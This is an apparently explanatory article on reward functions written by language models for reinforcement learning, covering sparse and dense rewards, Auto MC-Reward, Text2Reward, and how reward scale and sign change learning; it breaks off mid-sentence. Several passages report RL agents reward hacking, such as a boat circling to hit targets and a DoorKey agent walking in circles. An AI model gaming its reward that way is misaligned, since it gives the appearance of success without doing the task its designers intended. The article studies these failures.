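# Reward functions written by language models: dense and sparse rewards, their scale and sign, and tests in games

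## What a reward function does and why a language model is asked to write one

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the current state of an environment (such as a game or a simulated robot), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the reward the agent receives. The reward function is the code or formula that computes the reward, and it is the agent's only source of information about what its task is.

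One example is DoorKey, a puzzle in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds that researchers use for quick experiments. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick something up or toggle the door. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the green square or runs out of steps. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the puzzle's documentation page, the reward is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for success. If the limit is 100 steps, an agent that finishes in 20 receives 0.82 and one that finishes in 80 receives 0.28.

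What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards in one episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, often 0.99, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 0.82 on step 20 is worth about 0.68 at the start of the episode, and the reward of 0.28 on step 80 is worth about 0.13.

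### Sparse and dense rewards

DoorKey has a sparse reward, meaning one that arrives only at rare events such as reaching the goal or dying. Picking up the key and opening the door give no reward. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it gets a reward only if it happens to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal, in that order, within a single episode. Until then, every episode returns 0. An episode in which the agent carries the key to the door scores the same as one spent bumping into a wall, so the returns give the learning algorithm no basis for reinforcing one over the other. If random play succeeds once in 10,000 episodes, a training run of 3,000 episodes has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing no success.

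How much this matters depends on the size of the grid. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the sparse reward alone for 3,000 episodes, with ten seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run). On a 5×5 grid, the agents succeeded in 99.8% of their last 100 episodes. On an 8×8 grid with the same key, door and goal, they succeeded in 2.3%. A sparse reward can therefore be adequate if the agent reaches the goal by chance often enough to start learning.

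A dense reward function gives the agent rewards at many or all steps, to guide it towards the goal. In DoorKey, it might give 0.2 the first time the agent picks up the key and a further reward when the door opens. The agent can then learn to fetch the key before it has seen the green square. Wang and colleagues trained agents with reward functions that people had written and tuned by hand, and these agents solved the 8×8 grid in 100% of their final episodes.

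The learning algorithm in those runs was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which most studies of model-written rewards also use. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes over that batch, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. Because large changes can ruin a working policy, a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update.

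### Reward shaping and reward hacking

Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task's own reward to make learning faster. This can go wrong because the agent maximises the total, including the added rewards. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one reward function gave 0.02 for every forward step in the 8×8 grid, presumably to keep the agent moving. Fifty such steps add up to the maximum reward for reaching the green square, and reaching it ends the episode, which stops the step rewards. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

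In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known bugs of this sort to shaping that was not potential-based. Potential-based shaping adds only differences between the scores of states, a form that provably leaves the best policies unchanged and that a fixed reward per step does not have.

Walking in circles to collect a reward for each step is a case of reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. The classic example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Its boat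 repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course. Without needing to finish the race, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The points came from the game itself, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed that they would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting the same targets as a shaping reward, which is also fair, because anyone who wants the boat to finish is using points along the route as a stand-in for that goal. Whether a reward counts as the task's own or as a shaping reward depends on what one takes the task to be.

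An agent can also exploit penalties by doing nothing. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned hundreds of Atari 2600 games into reinforcement learning tasks in which the reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. In three of the games tested, *Double Dunk*, *Journey Escape* and *Tennis*, a policy of taking no action scored higher than every learning agent, because an agent that does nothing loses no points.

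### Why hand the job to a language model

Unlike an Atari game, Minecraft has no score, and it has no fixed storyline either, so someone has to supply the reward for anything an agent is to learn there. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulator and benchmark with thousands of Minecraft tasks, from shearing sheep to surviving for a set number of days. For 1,581 of these tasks, a program can check success, which gives a sparse reward with no extra work. The team wrote dense rewards for only a small subset, saying that each one takes a lot of work to craft.

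Their own results show how much a hand-written dense reward can help, and the remaining tasks had none. With a dense reward, agents learned to milk a cow in 62.8% of test episodes and to shear a sheep in 52.3%, while with the sparse reward alone they managed 0.0% on both. For fighting a spider, the success rates were 87.5% with the dense reward and 47.8% with the sparse reward alone, perhaps because a spider comes to the agent. These are averages over three seeds with a very wide spread (about 40 points either way for the cow), so the exact sizes of the differences are unreliable. Still, a reward that raises the success rate for milking from zero to more than half is useful, and writing one by hand for every task in a benchmark of this size is not practical.

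A language model has learned a lot about Minecraft and about keys and doors from its training text. There are three ways to turn that knowledge into reward.

A language model can score the agent's behaviour during training. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3. Each prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective (a few labelled examples or a short definition), a text account of what the agent had done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A parser turned the yes or no answer into a reward of 1 or 0. They tested the method on the Ultimatum Game, where the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money; on two-player matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma; and on a negotiation over books, hats and balls, where the agent had to bargain in a given style, such as stubbornly.

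| Task | GPT-3's rewards correct | Agent correct, GPT-3 reward | Agent correct, true reward | Agent correct, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 100% | 67% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 100% | 54% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 84% | 33% |

The baseline in the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation was a conventional classifier trained on the same handful of examples; in the matrix games it was GPT-3 without any stated objective. In the matrix games, agents were much more accurate than the rewards they learned from, because a game can have several correct outcomes and the agent needs to find only one, while Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 no credit for an answer that included any wrong outcome. Scrambling which payoffs went with which moves lowered GPT-3's accuracy for most objectives, and they suspected that it had learned the standard versions of these games from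 its training data. In the negotiation, where such memorization would not help, the agents came within four points of those trained on the true reward.

A language model can also compare pairs of behaviours. In *Beyond Human Preferences*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a rule-based program to describe two runs of an agent in words, including whether it reached the goal and how many steps it took, and asked a language model which run was better. They then trained a small neural network, a reward predictor, to give the preferred run the higher total reward, and used its output as the reward for PPO. In a MiniGrid task that ends when the agent unlocks a door, training converged after about 50,000 steps, while training with the original sparse reward took more than twice as long. They also tested a requirement that a standard reward would not include. When they added to the prompt that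 the agent should drop the key exactly three times, the agents learned to come close to that number.

The language model can instead write reward code once, before training starts. The environment then runs the code at every step, like any hand-written reward function, and the language model isn't used again unless someone asks it to revise the code.

### What code gains and what it gives up

The plainest difference between having a language model score behavior and having it write a reward function is the number of queries. Scoring every episode of one of the 3,000-episode DoorKey runs would take 3,000 queries, and ten seeds would take 30,000. Wang and colleagues used between one and four queries to design each reward function. The gap widens when the agent needs a reward at every step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, trained Minecraft agents for 256,000 frames with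 code from GPT-4. They called the model's share of the computation negligible because they queried it for each training run rather than for each action. Kwon and colleagues had to limit their queries for the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games, so they queried GPT-3 in batches and saved its answers for reuse. This works when a game has four outcomes but would help little in Minecraft. Pair comparison needs an intermediate number of queries, since they stop once the reward predictor is trained.

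People can also read code. The reward of 0.02 per forward step is one line in a short program, and anyone can see it, work out its effect on the return, and delete it. Li and colleagues, who designed a rival method, object to scoring by a model because the values come out of a black box, so nobody can interpret them or improve them from the agent's experience. That objection is a little strong, since one can check a model's scores against known answers, as Kwon and colleagues did, and reword the prompt when they are off. But one cannot tell from a wrong score which part of the prompt to change, whereas a wrong line of code can usually be found.

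Reward code can use only the variables that the environment exposes. Kwon and colleagues motivated their method by noting that it is not obvious how to write a reward function for a "versatile" negotiator. For their own evaluation, they defined a versatile agent as one that never makes the same proposal twice, which would fit in one line of code. A particular user's sense of the word is harder to code. They tested that too, in a pilot study in which ten people each picked a style and labelled three example negotiations. On a scale from 1 to 5, these users gave an average of 3.72 to agents trained towards their style and 1.56 to agents trained towards its opposite. Grid worlds and Minecraft seldom pose that problem, because a program can look up position, health, inventory and the distance to the nearest tree.

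### The first systems, in 2023

The survey *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) names a March 2023 paper by Kwon and colleagues as the first to use a large language model to design an agent's reward. Rewards written as code followed in June, when Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 turn conversational instructions into rewards for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand. One prompt had the model expand the instruction into a detailed description of the motion, and another had it convert this description into code.

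That code did not contain a reward function in the full sense. The researchers fixed the form in advance:

$$R(s, a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from satisfying one condition, such as its body height minus a desired height $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns this gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much the condition counts. People wrote the conditions, and GPT-4 chose the weights and targets. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made skills.

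No agent learned anything in these tests, however. Yu and colleagues passed the reward to a planner, which searches again at every moment for the next few actions that score best, so a user could watch the result and correct it immediately. A policy trained by PPO can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward over many thousands of steps, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how well a model's rewards would work in that kind of training.

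Later in 2023, Text2Reward had a language model write whole dense reward functions from a task description and a compact summary of the environment, and Eureka ran an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidate functions, training agents in simulation to see which worked. Both focused on robot control. In December, Auto MC-Reward applied reward code to Minecraft, with the unusual restriction that the model decides only whether a reward is positive, negative or zero.

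## How a language model is asked for a reward function

To get reward code from a language model, a researcher has to describe the task, explain how the environment works and list the variables the code may read. Li and colleagues published the prompts they used for Auto MC-Reward, along with reward functions that GPT-4 wrote in reply, so readers can follow a request from beginning to end.

### The request in Auto MC-Reward

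Li and colleagues begin by telling GPT-4 that it is a proficient Minecraft player who should help write reward functions. They then describe the task, which in one case is to find and approach a diamond without dying. The agent starts underground at height 11 with an iron pickaxe, and it succeeds once it is within 2 metres of a diamond. They also give a basic procedure, which is to explore horizontally, face the diamond and approach it.

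They deliberately leave out strategy, such as how to search a cave system or the fact that lava kills, so that the method will carry over to other tasks. They do include a little in the tree task, where they tell GPT-4 that wood is sparse on the plains and that the agent may need to walk a long way. This is a mild hint about where the difficulty lies, and GPT-4 surely knew it already.

The prompt then gives facts about the game. The agent sees 35 degrees to either side and 30 degrees up and down, to a distance of 64 metres. In one step it can move 0.2 metres or turn 15 degrees. To break a block, it typically has to stand still and attack for 60 steps in a row. Without that last fact, a model might write a reward function that penalises standing still, and therefore mining. The prompt also lists common block names, because code that looks for a misspelled block never finds it and raises no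 error.

The reward function then gets six inputs. Some of them are dictionaries, which in Python are collections of values stored under names.

| Input | Contents |
|---|---|
| `current_nearest_blocks` | For each type of block in view, the distance to the nearest one and its direction |
| `previous_nearest_blocks` | The same, one step earlier |
| `inventory_change` | Items gained or lost since the last step |
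| `health` | A number from 0 (dead) to 10 (full health) |
| `past_agent_positions` | The agent's position and viewing direction at every step so far |
| `GLOBAL_DATA` | A dictionary that starts empty, in which the code can save things for later steps |

If the nearest visible wood is 24.7 metres away, the first dictionary's entry for "wood" starts with 24.7. If no wood is in view, the dictionary has no entry for it.

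GPT-4 must write two functions from these inputs. `sparse` covers reaching the goal and heavy punishments such as death, and `dense` covers signals along the way. The functions can return numbers of any size, but only the signs matter, because a fixed last line converts the `sparse` result to ±1 or zero and the `dense` result to ±0.1 or zero, then adds them.

GPT-4 must reply with only code, so Li and colleagues have it write its design thoughts as comments at the top of the function. They compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. When GPT-4 revises the function after a round of training, it gets the old code back and can read in the comments what each part was for.

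Little of this is specific to Minecraft. When Li and colleagues tried the method on a MiniGrid task where the agent must cross a room with streams of lava, they rewrote only the prompt's task description, game facts and list of inputs.

### The finished function for finding diamonds

The printed function for the diamond task is the result of several revisions. Both of its parts start at zero and add or subtract as follows.

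| Part | Condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| `dense` | A diamond is in view now and was in view one step ago, and is nearer now | +1 |
| `dense` | The same, but the diamond is farther away now | −1 |
| `dense` | Lava is in view | −1 |
| `dense` | The camera points above the horizontal, or more than 45 degrees below it | −2 |
| `dense` | Health is lower than at the previous step | −1 |
| `sparse` | A diamond is in view and less than 2 metres away | a large positive number |
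| `sparse` | Health is 0 | −100 |

Only the approach line in `dense` adds to the total, so the total is positive only when the agent gets nearer to a visible diamond with no lava in view, the camera in range and no loss of health. During the approach, the total is 0 if lava is in view, or −1 if the camera is tilted upwards instead.

According to its comment, the lava line applies when the agent is close to lava. The code checks only whether lava is in view, so a pool 50 metres away brings the same penalty as one at the agent's feet. This may do little harm in narrow tunnels, where most visible lava is near, but anyone who read only the comments would misunderstand what the function does.

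Li and colleagues describe the camera line as a fix, added after agents had learned to look up or down to get the lava out of view.

What surprised me least about the task and most about the code is missing from the table altogether.

No line of the function rewards exploring. Diamonds are rare, so none is in view for most of an episode, and `dense` returns zero or a negative number whichever way the agent goes. The searching has to come from the agent's starting policy, which was trained to imitate about 153 hours of recorded play by another Minecraft agent. Li and colleagues penalise drifting too far from that policy so that the agent doesn't forget how to dig tunnels. They also describe a revision that rewarded visiting new places, but the printed function has no such line, so the revision may come from a different run.

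### Why the function needs a memory

The environment calls the reward function at every step, and values computed on one step are lost unless the code saves them. The inputs include the previous step's distances to blocks, but only the current health value. To tell whether the agent has just been hurt, the code saves the health value in `GLOBAL_DATA` at the end of each step and compares it with the new value on the next. There is no earlier value on the first step, so the code checks that one exists before using it.

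As another example, Li and colleagues describe a function for approaching trees that saves the distance to the tree at each step. The tree function they print instead reads the previous distance from its inputs.

A reward function also needs memory if it should give a reward only once. Suppose a reward function for DoorKey gives 0.2 at every step the agent is holding the key. After five steps, the agent has collected as much as it could ever get for reaching the goal. Rewarding each pickup has the same problem, because MiniGrid lets the agent drop the key and pick it up repeatedly. The code has to record that it has already given the reward. Wang and colleagues provide a dictionary for this purpose, which is emptied at the start of each episode.

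The diamond function can be exploited because it doesn't record how close the agent has already come to the diamond. It subtracts 1 for a retreat only if the diamond is in view before and after the step. The agent's view extends only 30 degrees above its line of sight, so an agent that looks 45 degrees down, which the camera line allows, can't see a diamond at eye level. It could then back away without a penalty, look up, and collect +1 for every step of a second approach. If the code saved the smallest distance so far and gave a reward only when the agent got closer than that, repeating the approach would earn nothing. Li and colleagues mention no agent that found this loop, perhaps because training was short and started from competent play.

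### Text2Reward: the environment as Python classes

Auto MC-Reward's inputs suit a game where mostly distances matter. A reward function for a robot arm needs more information, such as positions, rotations, speeds, the state of the gripper and the shape of a chair. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), people who knew the environment described it as a set of Python classes, each listing the attributes and functions of one kind of object. In the paper's example, the environment contains `cubeA`, a rigid object. Every rigid object has a pose and a velocity, and every pose has a position `p` and a rotation `q`, so the language model can write `self.cubeA.pose.p` to get the cube's position.

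The description is shorter than a flat list of everything in the simulator because it defines a rigid object only once, however many the simulator contains. Much of it can also be reused for other tasks. Xie and colleagues expected a model to understand this format easily because its training data contains so much Python.

Their prompt gives the model far more help with reward design than Auto MC-Reward's does. It lists the usual ingredients of a reward for handling objects: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal state, a penalty on the robot's actions, and optional constraints. It also recommends rewarding the task in stages, using nested if-statements. The model sets the size of every term itself. In the zero-shot version, the model works from this description alone. In the few-shot version, it also sees one example, the tested reward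 code for the most similar task in a library that excludes the task itself.

Xie and colleagues tested rewards written by a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 17 tasks with simulated robot arms. On 13 of them, the generated rewards did about as well as or better than rewards written by experts, in both success rate and speed of learning. The researchers tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones, which if anything favours the experts. They had no expert rewards to compare with for two simulated walking robots, so they watched 100 attempts at each of six new behaviours, such as a backflip, and judged 94% to 100% of the attempts at each behaviour successful.

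They also adapted the prompt of Yu and colleagues, in which the model fills in the weights and targets of a fixed formula. On one of the two robot-arm benchmarks, this method could handle only two tasks, because the formula treats an object as a single point, which doesn't work for gripping something like a swivel chair.

In the printed code for lifting a cube, the zero-shot reward function adds up terms for approaching, grasping and lifting, so all of them apply all the time. The few-shot function, written with the help of a worked example, rewards lifting only after the robot has grasped the cube. Xie and colleagues credit this staging for much of the few-shot version's advantage, although the zero-shot version did better on some tasks where the example was a poor match.

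They also suggest that the model can tune the sizes of rewards, since its few-shot code for moving a cube to a target has the same structure as the experts' code but different weights. Most likely, though, the model copied the weights from the example in its prompt. Its code for the moving task gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, exactly as the experts' code for the lifting task does. Its code for lifting gives 5 and 1, which are the experts' numbers for the moving task. The numbers worked, but they are not evidence that GPT-4 could choose good ones.

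A user could also watch a video of the trained robot and comment on it, without seeing the code. When the simulated four-legged robot learned to lie down on its back, one comment about its orientation was enough to produce a reward for lying the right way up. For stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first attempt had used a worked example. The gains were smaller when the first attempt was zero-shot code.

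### Choosing which variables the reward may read

Both of these prompts give the model a selection made by people, while others leave more of the selecting to the model. Eureka puts the environment's source code in the prompt. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses a standard prompt for every method it compares, which asks for a function using "useful variables from the environment". That prompt includes a sample first line for the function with only two inputs, the positions of an object and its goal.

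A sample like that may be enough when there are ten variables, but Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 in *Text2Touch*. They wanted a robot hand with touch sensors to keep turning an object without dropping it. The models they tried often wrote code with syntax errors or variables of the wrong type, so they replaced the generic sample with one that listed every available variable by name and type. The table shows the solve rate, the share of episodes in which the hand met more than one of its rotation targets.

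| Model | Generic sample | Full list of variables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 16% |

Three models failed without the list and had some success with it, while the other two performed the same either way. The prompts behind these figures also let the model scale a bonus for success and a penalty for dropping the object. When the prompts didn't allow this scaling, every model scored 0% with or without the list.

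The models were shown all the variables, but their best reward functions used only 5 to 12 of them, while the human-engineered reward for the same task used 66. The best policies trained on the models' functions turned the object slightly more, 5.3 to 5.5 rotations per episode compared with 4.9 for the human-engineered reward, but their episodes also ended a few seconds sooner.

Some later systems make listing the variables a separate step. *MLREF* (2026) requires the model to write down the relevant variables, with their types and shapes, before it writes any reward code. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the state is a row of unnamed numbers. One model uses a description of the system to work out what each number stands for, and then another writes the reward.

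Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, search over the "reward observation space", their term for the variables a reward function reads and the operations it performs on them. They saw a problem in repeated searches like Eureka's, where the model is given the best code from the last round and writes new candidates. If that code is mediocre, the model tends to write similar code with the same variables. It also has no record of what earlier rounds tried.

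Their remedy is a table with a row for every variable in the environment, recording how often past reward functions have used the variable and how much success they had with it. To measure success, they divide each function's success rate equally among the variables it uses. If a function uses four variables and its agent succeeds 60% of the time, each variable gets 0.15. Code that fails to run doesn't count. The prompt encourages the model to pick variables with high credit and few uses. The table stays the same size however long the search goes on, so it takes up much less of the prompt than a full history would.

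Heng and colleagues also have the model change one thing at a time. In odd-numbered rounds it looks for different variables, and in even-numbered rounds it keeps the variables and changes how the code uses them. If success is still below a threshold, the model keeps looking for variables and is given only a shortened version of the previous code, so that it doesn't copy it too closely. Beforehand, a second language model rewrites the user's task description to match the code that measures success.

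They compared this with Eureka on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, with 5 rounds of 16 candidates for each method. Their method did better on 9 tasks, equally well on 5 and slightly worse on 6. This lead is small, and if the two methods were equally good, theirs would still do better on at least 9 of the 15 untied tasks about 30% of the time.

The evidence for the table is stronger than the evidence for the method as a whole. Adding the table raised the average success rate on one door-closing task from 0.37 to 0.59. Heng and colleagues blame the six losses to Eureka on thresholds that were too high, which kept the model choosing variables so that it never refined the code. With a lower threshold, their method narrowly beat Eureka on the two of these tasks that they retested (0.54 against 0.50, and 1.00 against 0.96), but they lowered the threshold only after seeing the first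 results.

The equal split of credit is also crude, because a useless variable that happens to appear in a good function gets as much credit as the one that made it work. This should average out with enough candidates, but 80 functions are not many when there are dozens of variables. The approach probably helps most in environments with many variables. Heng and colleagues left out nine simpler tasks because they had few variables, and Eureka already did well on them.

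### What someone has to supply

All of these methods assume that the variables exist and have sensible names. In Auto MC-Reward, the simulator provides the variables, and people choose which ones to give the language model. When Li and colleagues changed the task from approaching a cow to killing one, the six inputs were no longer enough, so they added the damage the agent had dealt and the number of creatures of each kind it had killed. GPT-4 could not have requested these two variables because its prompt had not listed them.

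The trained agent does not necessarily need the variables that the reward code uses, because that code runs only during training. Li and colleagues' agent plays from the screen image and its own position. They consider it unfair for an agent to use the game's internal map of surrounding blocks while playing, but their reward code uses distances to blocks throughout training. This is reasonable in a simulator, where that information is readily available. Field and colleagues similarly train one policy with full information, then train a second to copy it using only touch and joint positions.

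A simulator supplies this information directly, but on a real robot it must be measured or estimated. When Xie and colleagues moved policies from simulation to a real arm, they had to estimate the positions of the cubes, which the policies took as input, with a depth camera and an image-segmentation model. Anyone who wanted to continue training on a real robot with the reward code would have to do the same for every variable the code reads.

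A complete description of the variables prevents many errors. With a basic prompt, Wang and colleagues found functions that mixed up MiniGrid's numbered actions or read fields that didn't exist. When the prompt described all seven actions and every available field, none of the functions they checked had either fault. More fields are not always better, though, since removing a text description of events did no harm in their tests. They limit their claims to tasks with a curated set of meaningful variables and have not tested rewards computed from raw pixels.

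A language model can't easily write a condition such as "if the agent is nearer to the key" when the code's only input is a grid of colours. For Atari games, OCALM therefore gives the model descriptions of the objects on the screen. *Octax* (2025), a collection of arcade games for the CHIP-8 virtual machine, includes a test in which the game's values are available but unnamed. GPT-4o-mini gets a game's assembly code without labels or documentation and has to work out which of 16 numbered registers hold the score and which show that the game is over. A person who has named those registers has already done much of the work of writing the reward.

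## How the size and sign of rewards change what the agent learns

Once reward code can read the right variables, someone has to choose the numbers it returns. Some changes to those numbers can't affect which policy is best, but others that look just as harmless can make an agent prefer dying to finishing its task.

### Multiplying every reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With rewards ten times as large, the DoorKey returns of 0.68 and 0.13 become 6.8 and 1.3, and the quicker agent still has the higher return.

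The agent may still learn differently, because the size of a reward affects the size of each learning update. Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

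Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, a number such as 0.1 that scales each update.

If all the estimates start at 0, a reward of 1 moves the first one to 0.1 and a reward of 100 moves it to 10. The agent still picks the same actions, because all its estimates grow in proportion. If the estimates start at 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to about 0.6, but a reward of 0.001 leaves it slightly below 0.5, so the action that earned the reward now looks worse than actions the agent hasn't tried. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives the general condition: the first update raises the estimate only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value, which is 0.005 here. A neural network starts with whatever estimates it happens to produce, so a very small reward can fail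 to raise them. Very large rewards also cause problems. PPO trains its estimates of the return by reducing their squared error, and rewards ten times as large make that error a hundred times as large.

Multiplying rewards preserves the ranking only if it applies to all of them. A language model usually sets the size of the added rewards relative to the task's own, and that ratio strongly affects what the agent learns. At γ = 0.99, walking forever is worth 2 at the 0.02 per step that kept agents circling, but 0.2 at 0.002 per step.

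### Adding a constant to every step

Adding a constant k to the reward at every step increases the return of an episode of T steps by

$$k + \gamma k + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}k = k\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant k to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank if episodes never end, because every policy's discounted return changes by the same k/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times k. The ranking also stays the same if all episodes have the same fixed length. But if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, longer episodes gain more from a positive constant and lose more from a negative one.

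The table shows this for DoorKey with γ = 0.99, a limit of 100 steps, and an added pool of lava that ends the episode.

| Episode | Original return | +0.05 per step | −0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal on step 20 | 0.68 | 1.59 | −0.23 |
| Reaches the goal on step 80 | 0.13 | 2.89 | −2.64 |
| Runs out of time on step 100 | 0 | 3.17 | −3.17 |
| Falls into lava on step 3 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

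If 0.05 is added to the reward at each step, the agent gains by staying away from the green square for as long as it can. If 0.05 is subtracted instead, it does best to jump into the lava, because the penalties for the 17 further steps to the goal would add up to more than the goal's reward. Smaller constants can also cause these reversals. An agent that could finish in 20 steps does better to wait until the last step of the episode once the bonus exceeds about 0.014 per step, and jumping into the lava gives a higher total reward than reaching the goal once the penalty exceeds about 0.044 per step.

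A penalty for dying can fix the second problem, but it has to be large compared with the step penalty. If the step penalty is 0.05, a death penalty of 5 is always enough, because even an agent that lived forever could lose no more than 5 in step penalties.

Positive and negative rewards have opposite effects on whether an agent tries to end an episode, because ending it is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero forever after. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved results of this kind for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and some alternative has positive value, but it seeks death if its rewards are always negative. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to make an agent that avoids death seek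 it.

A reward function can have this bias without anyone adding a constant. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found it in imitation learning (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018), where a classifier learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's and the agent gets a reward for fooling it. One common formula for this reward never gives a negative value. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The formula gives about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and almost nothing for stepping back from state 2 to state 1, which the expert never does. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77, while a route that steps back once before finishing has a return of 1.06.

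They also trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls over. The classifier had learned nothing, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step, yet it still reached about a third of the expert's score. A decent score can therefore come from the sign of the reward alone. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tasks that test for this effect. In both, the agent can shuttle between two states or leave and end the episode, but every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A learning method biased towards ending episodes early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

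Some researchers choose the sign of the rewards to suit the task. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) restricts rewards to negative values for a landing task, where ending the episode generally means success. Negative rewards would be a poor choice for Minecraft, where an episode can end because the agent dies in lava. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends positive rewards when episodes end at a failure such as falling over, partly because this removes the need to tune a separate penalty for failure.

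### When a penalty per step helps

If reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, a step penalty favours the shortest route and can also make learning much faster. Earlier work had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge could need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. Koenig and Simmons showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that a simple change to the task's representation avoids this exponential growth. Their longer paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), describes the change as penalising the agent for each action.

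If all the estimates start at 0 and the only reward is 1 at the goal, the update formula leaves every estimate at 0 until the first success, so the agent wanders at random. With a reward of −1 per step instead and a learning rate (α) of 0.1, the estimate for an action drops to −0.1 as soon as the agent tries it. The next time the agent is in that state, it prefers an action it hasn't tried. With A actions and S states, the number of steps needed to first reach the goal then grows no faster than A × S².

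Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, repeated the comparison in a corridor of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and agents learned faster with the step penalty. The difference in value between the best action and the second best was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty, so an agent with slightly inaccurate estimates is more likely to choose the best action under the penalty.

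Discounting makes a step penalty less effective at keeping the agent out of traps, which are places it can't leave, such as the bottom of a staircase for a wheeled robot. Koenig and Liu (2002) studied this case in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*. Without discounting, being stuck forever at −1 per step gives an infinite total penalty, so the best plan reaches the goal for certain if any plan can. At γ = 0.99, the total is only 100. A safe route of 200 steps then has a total penalty of 87, while a 20-step shortcut that ends in a trap 80% of the time averages 84, so the shortcut is the better plan. A discounted reward of 1 at the goal also favours the shortcut, with an expected value of 0.17 against 0.14 for the safe route.

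### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For DoorKey, the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.3 while the agent holds the key and 0.6 once the door is open. The added rewards at γ = 0.99 are as follows.

| Event | Added reward |
|---|---|
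| Picking up the key | 0.99 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.297 |
| Each further step with the key, door closed | 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 |
| Opening the door | 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.294 |
| Each further step with the door open | 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006 |
| Reaching the green square, potential 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |

Over a whole episode, almost everything cancels. For three steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

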